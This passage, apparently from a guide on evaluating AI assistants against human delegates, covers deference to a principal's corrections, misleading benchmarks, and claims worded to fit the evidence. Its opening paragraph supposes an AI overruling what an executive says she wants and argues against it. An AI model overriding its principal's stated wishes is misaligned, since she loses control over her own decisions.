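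The most serious mistake is to go from guessing what the executive wants to overruling what she says she wants. Beating a human delegate doesn't justify this, because the delegate was also only guessing at her wishes. Suppose each message has two possible readings, the AI picks the right one 95% of the time, and the executive misreports her own meaning 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 5.9% of messages, with the AI wrong on 4.95% and the executive wrong on 0.95%. The AI is therefore wrong in about 84% of their disagreements. Even an AI that reads her messages far better than any secretary should defer when she corrects it.

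That calculation concerns only what she meant. If the AI knows a fact she has forgotten, it can still add a note instead of silently overriding her.

Confident interpretations, repeated often enough, might also change what people want. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might lead users to distorted beliefs, value judgements that were not really their own, or actions at odds with their values. Anthropic, which makes Claude and so has an interest in the conclusion, describes the AI's influence on users' personal decisions as helpful in the vast majority of cases. The study is still a reason not to assume that every confident suggestion does harm. The narrower danger in delegation is that a principal who has heard that the AI knows her better than her staff do may doubt her own correct memory of what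 she meant.

### When people claim too little

An executive who distrusts a good assistant also loses time. If its true error rate is 3% but she believes it is 14%, she will check every plan. In the example with hour-long mistakes, each check takes three minutes and saves 1.4 on average, so checking 20 plans wastes about half an hour. She may also make the assistant ask questions whose answers it could safely have inferred, or pay a human who does the job less well. Someone who can't afford a human assistant may go without help.

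Old results are a common cause of needless distrust. Läubli and colleagues had good grounds to reject the parity claim for the system they studied, but anyone who cites their result today as evidence that machines translate worse than professionals is relying on a finding nearly a decade out of date. *REBEAL* (2026) concludes that the human reference translations used in such tests are no longer the best translations, and that automatic quality metrics don't detect the change. Reference translations vary in quality, so this doesn't establish that machines beat every professional, but it reverses the ranking that many denials of parity relied on. Tests of delegates built around GPT-4o could go out of date in the same way.

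Weak settings can also hide an AI's ability, as the low reasoning settings may have done in the shopping comparison that people won. Answer formats can hide it too. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks required a structured format, which can be difficult for a model to produce. An assistant might choose the right plan for Thursday and score zero because it put the date in the wrong field. They suggest testing the formatting separately and allowing retries. Before concluding that an AI can't do something, an experimenter should test it with good settings, the tools it would normally have, and a reasonable prompt.

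The choice of questions can bias a test against AI even when every setting is fair. *Humanity's First Exam* aimed for prompts on which a model's failure would look absurd, and IntentGrasp built its hard set from questions that every open model had failed. Both are sensible ways to find weaknesses, but neither paper also searched for easy questions that people get wrong. Current models might look superhuman for the same reason if a test used only messages that trained human assistants had misread.

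Critics also tend to compare AI with perfection. In the translation re-evaluation, one of the researchers marked errors in translations of the same 150 sentences, without knowing who had produced them. The machine's translation had at least one error in 118 sentences, compared with 81 and 103 for two professional translations. The machine did worse than both, but by much less than a reader who saw only its own count would think.

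### Wording that fits the evidence

A careful claim names the model, the people, the task and the conditions. The table gives example wording for several kinds of result, using invented figures.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| The model outscored online recruits on one test without questions | "On this test, the model picked the recorded reading more often than people recruited online." |
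| The test found no significant difference | "The test did not detect a difference; the model could be up to 6 points worse or 4 points better." |
| The whole confidence interval lies above a deficit of 3 points, fixed beforehand | "The model was no more than 3 points less accurate than this group of people." |
| The model beat trained newcomers by the required margin, on sealed statements from many principals | "The model read office instructions like these more accurately than trained assistants who were new to the principal." |
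| With questions allowed, the model also cost principals less time | "For this work, the model got more right and took less of the principal's time." |
| The model usually succeeded, but not on every repeat | "The model was right 97% of the time on single tries, and consistently right on 86% of tasks." |
| People outscored an older model at a low reasoning setting | "People outscored this model, at this setting, on this date." |

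None of these sentences is enough to establish whether the AI may act without asking. That depends on how much harm a mistake would do and on what the principal has authorised, so a developer who recommends letting the AI do so should give separate evidence about serious errors.

Microsoft could have described its 2018 result similarly: "Bilingual crowd workers rated single sentences from news stories, half of them originally written in English, and did not detect a difference between our best system and one professional translation." That claim would have been less impressive, but the later re-evaluation would not have contradicted it.
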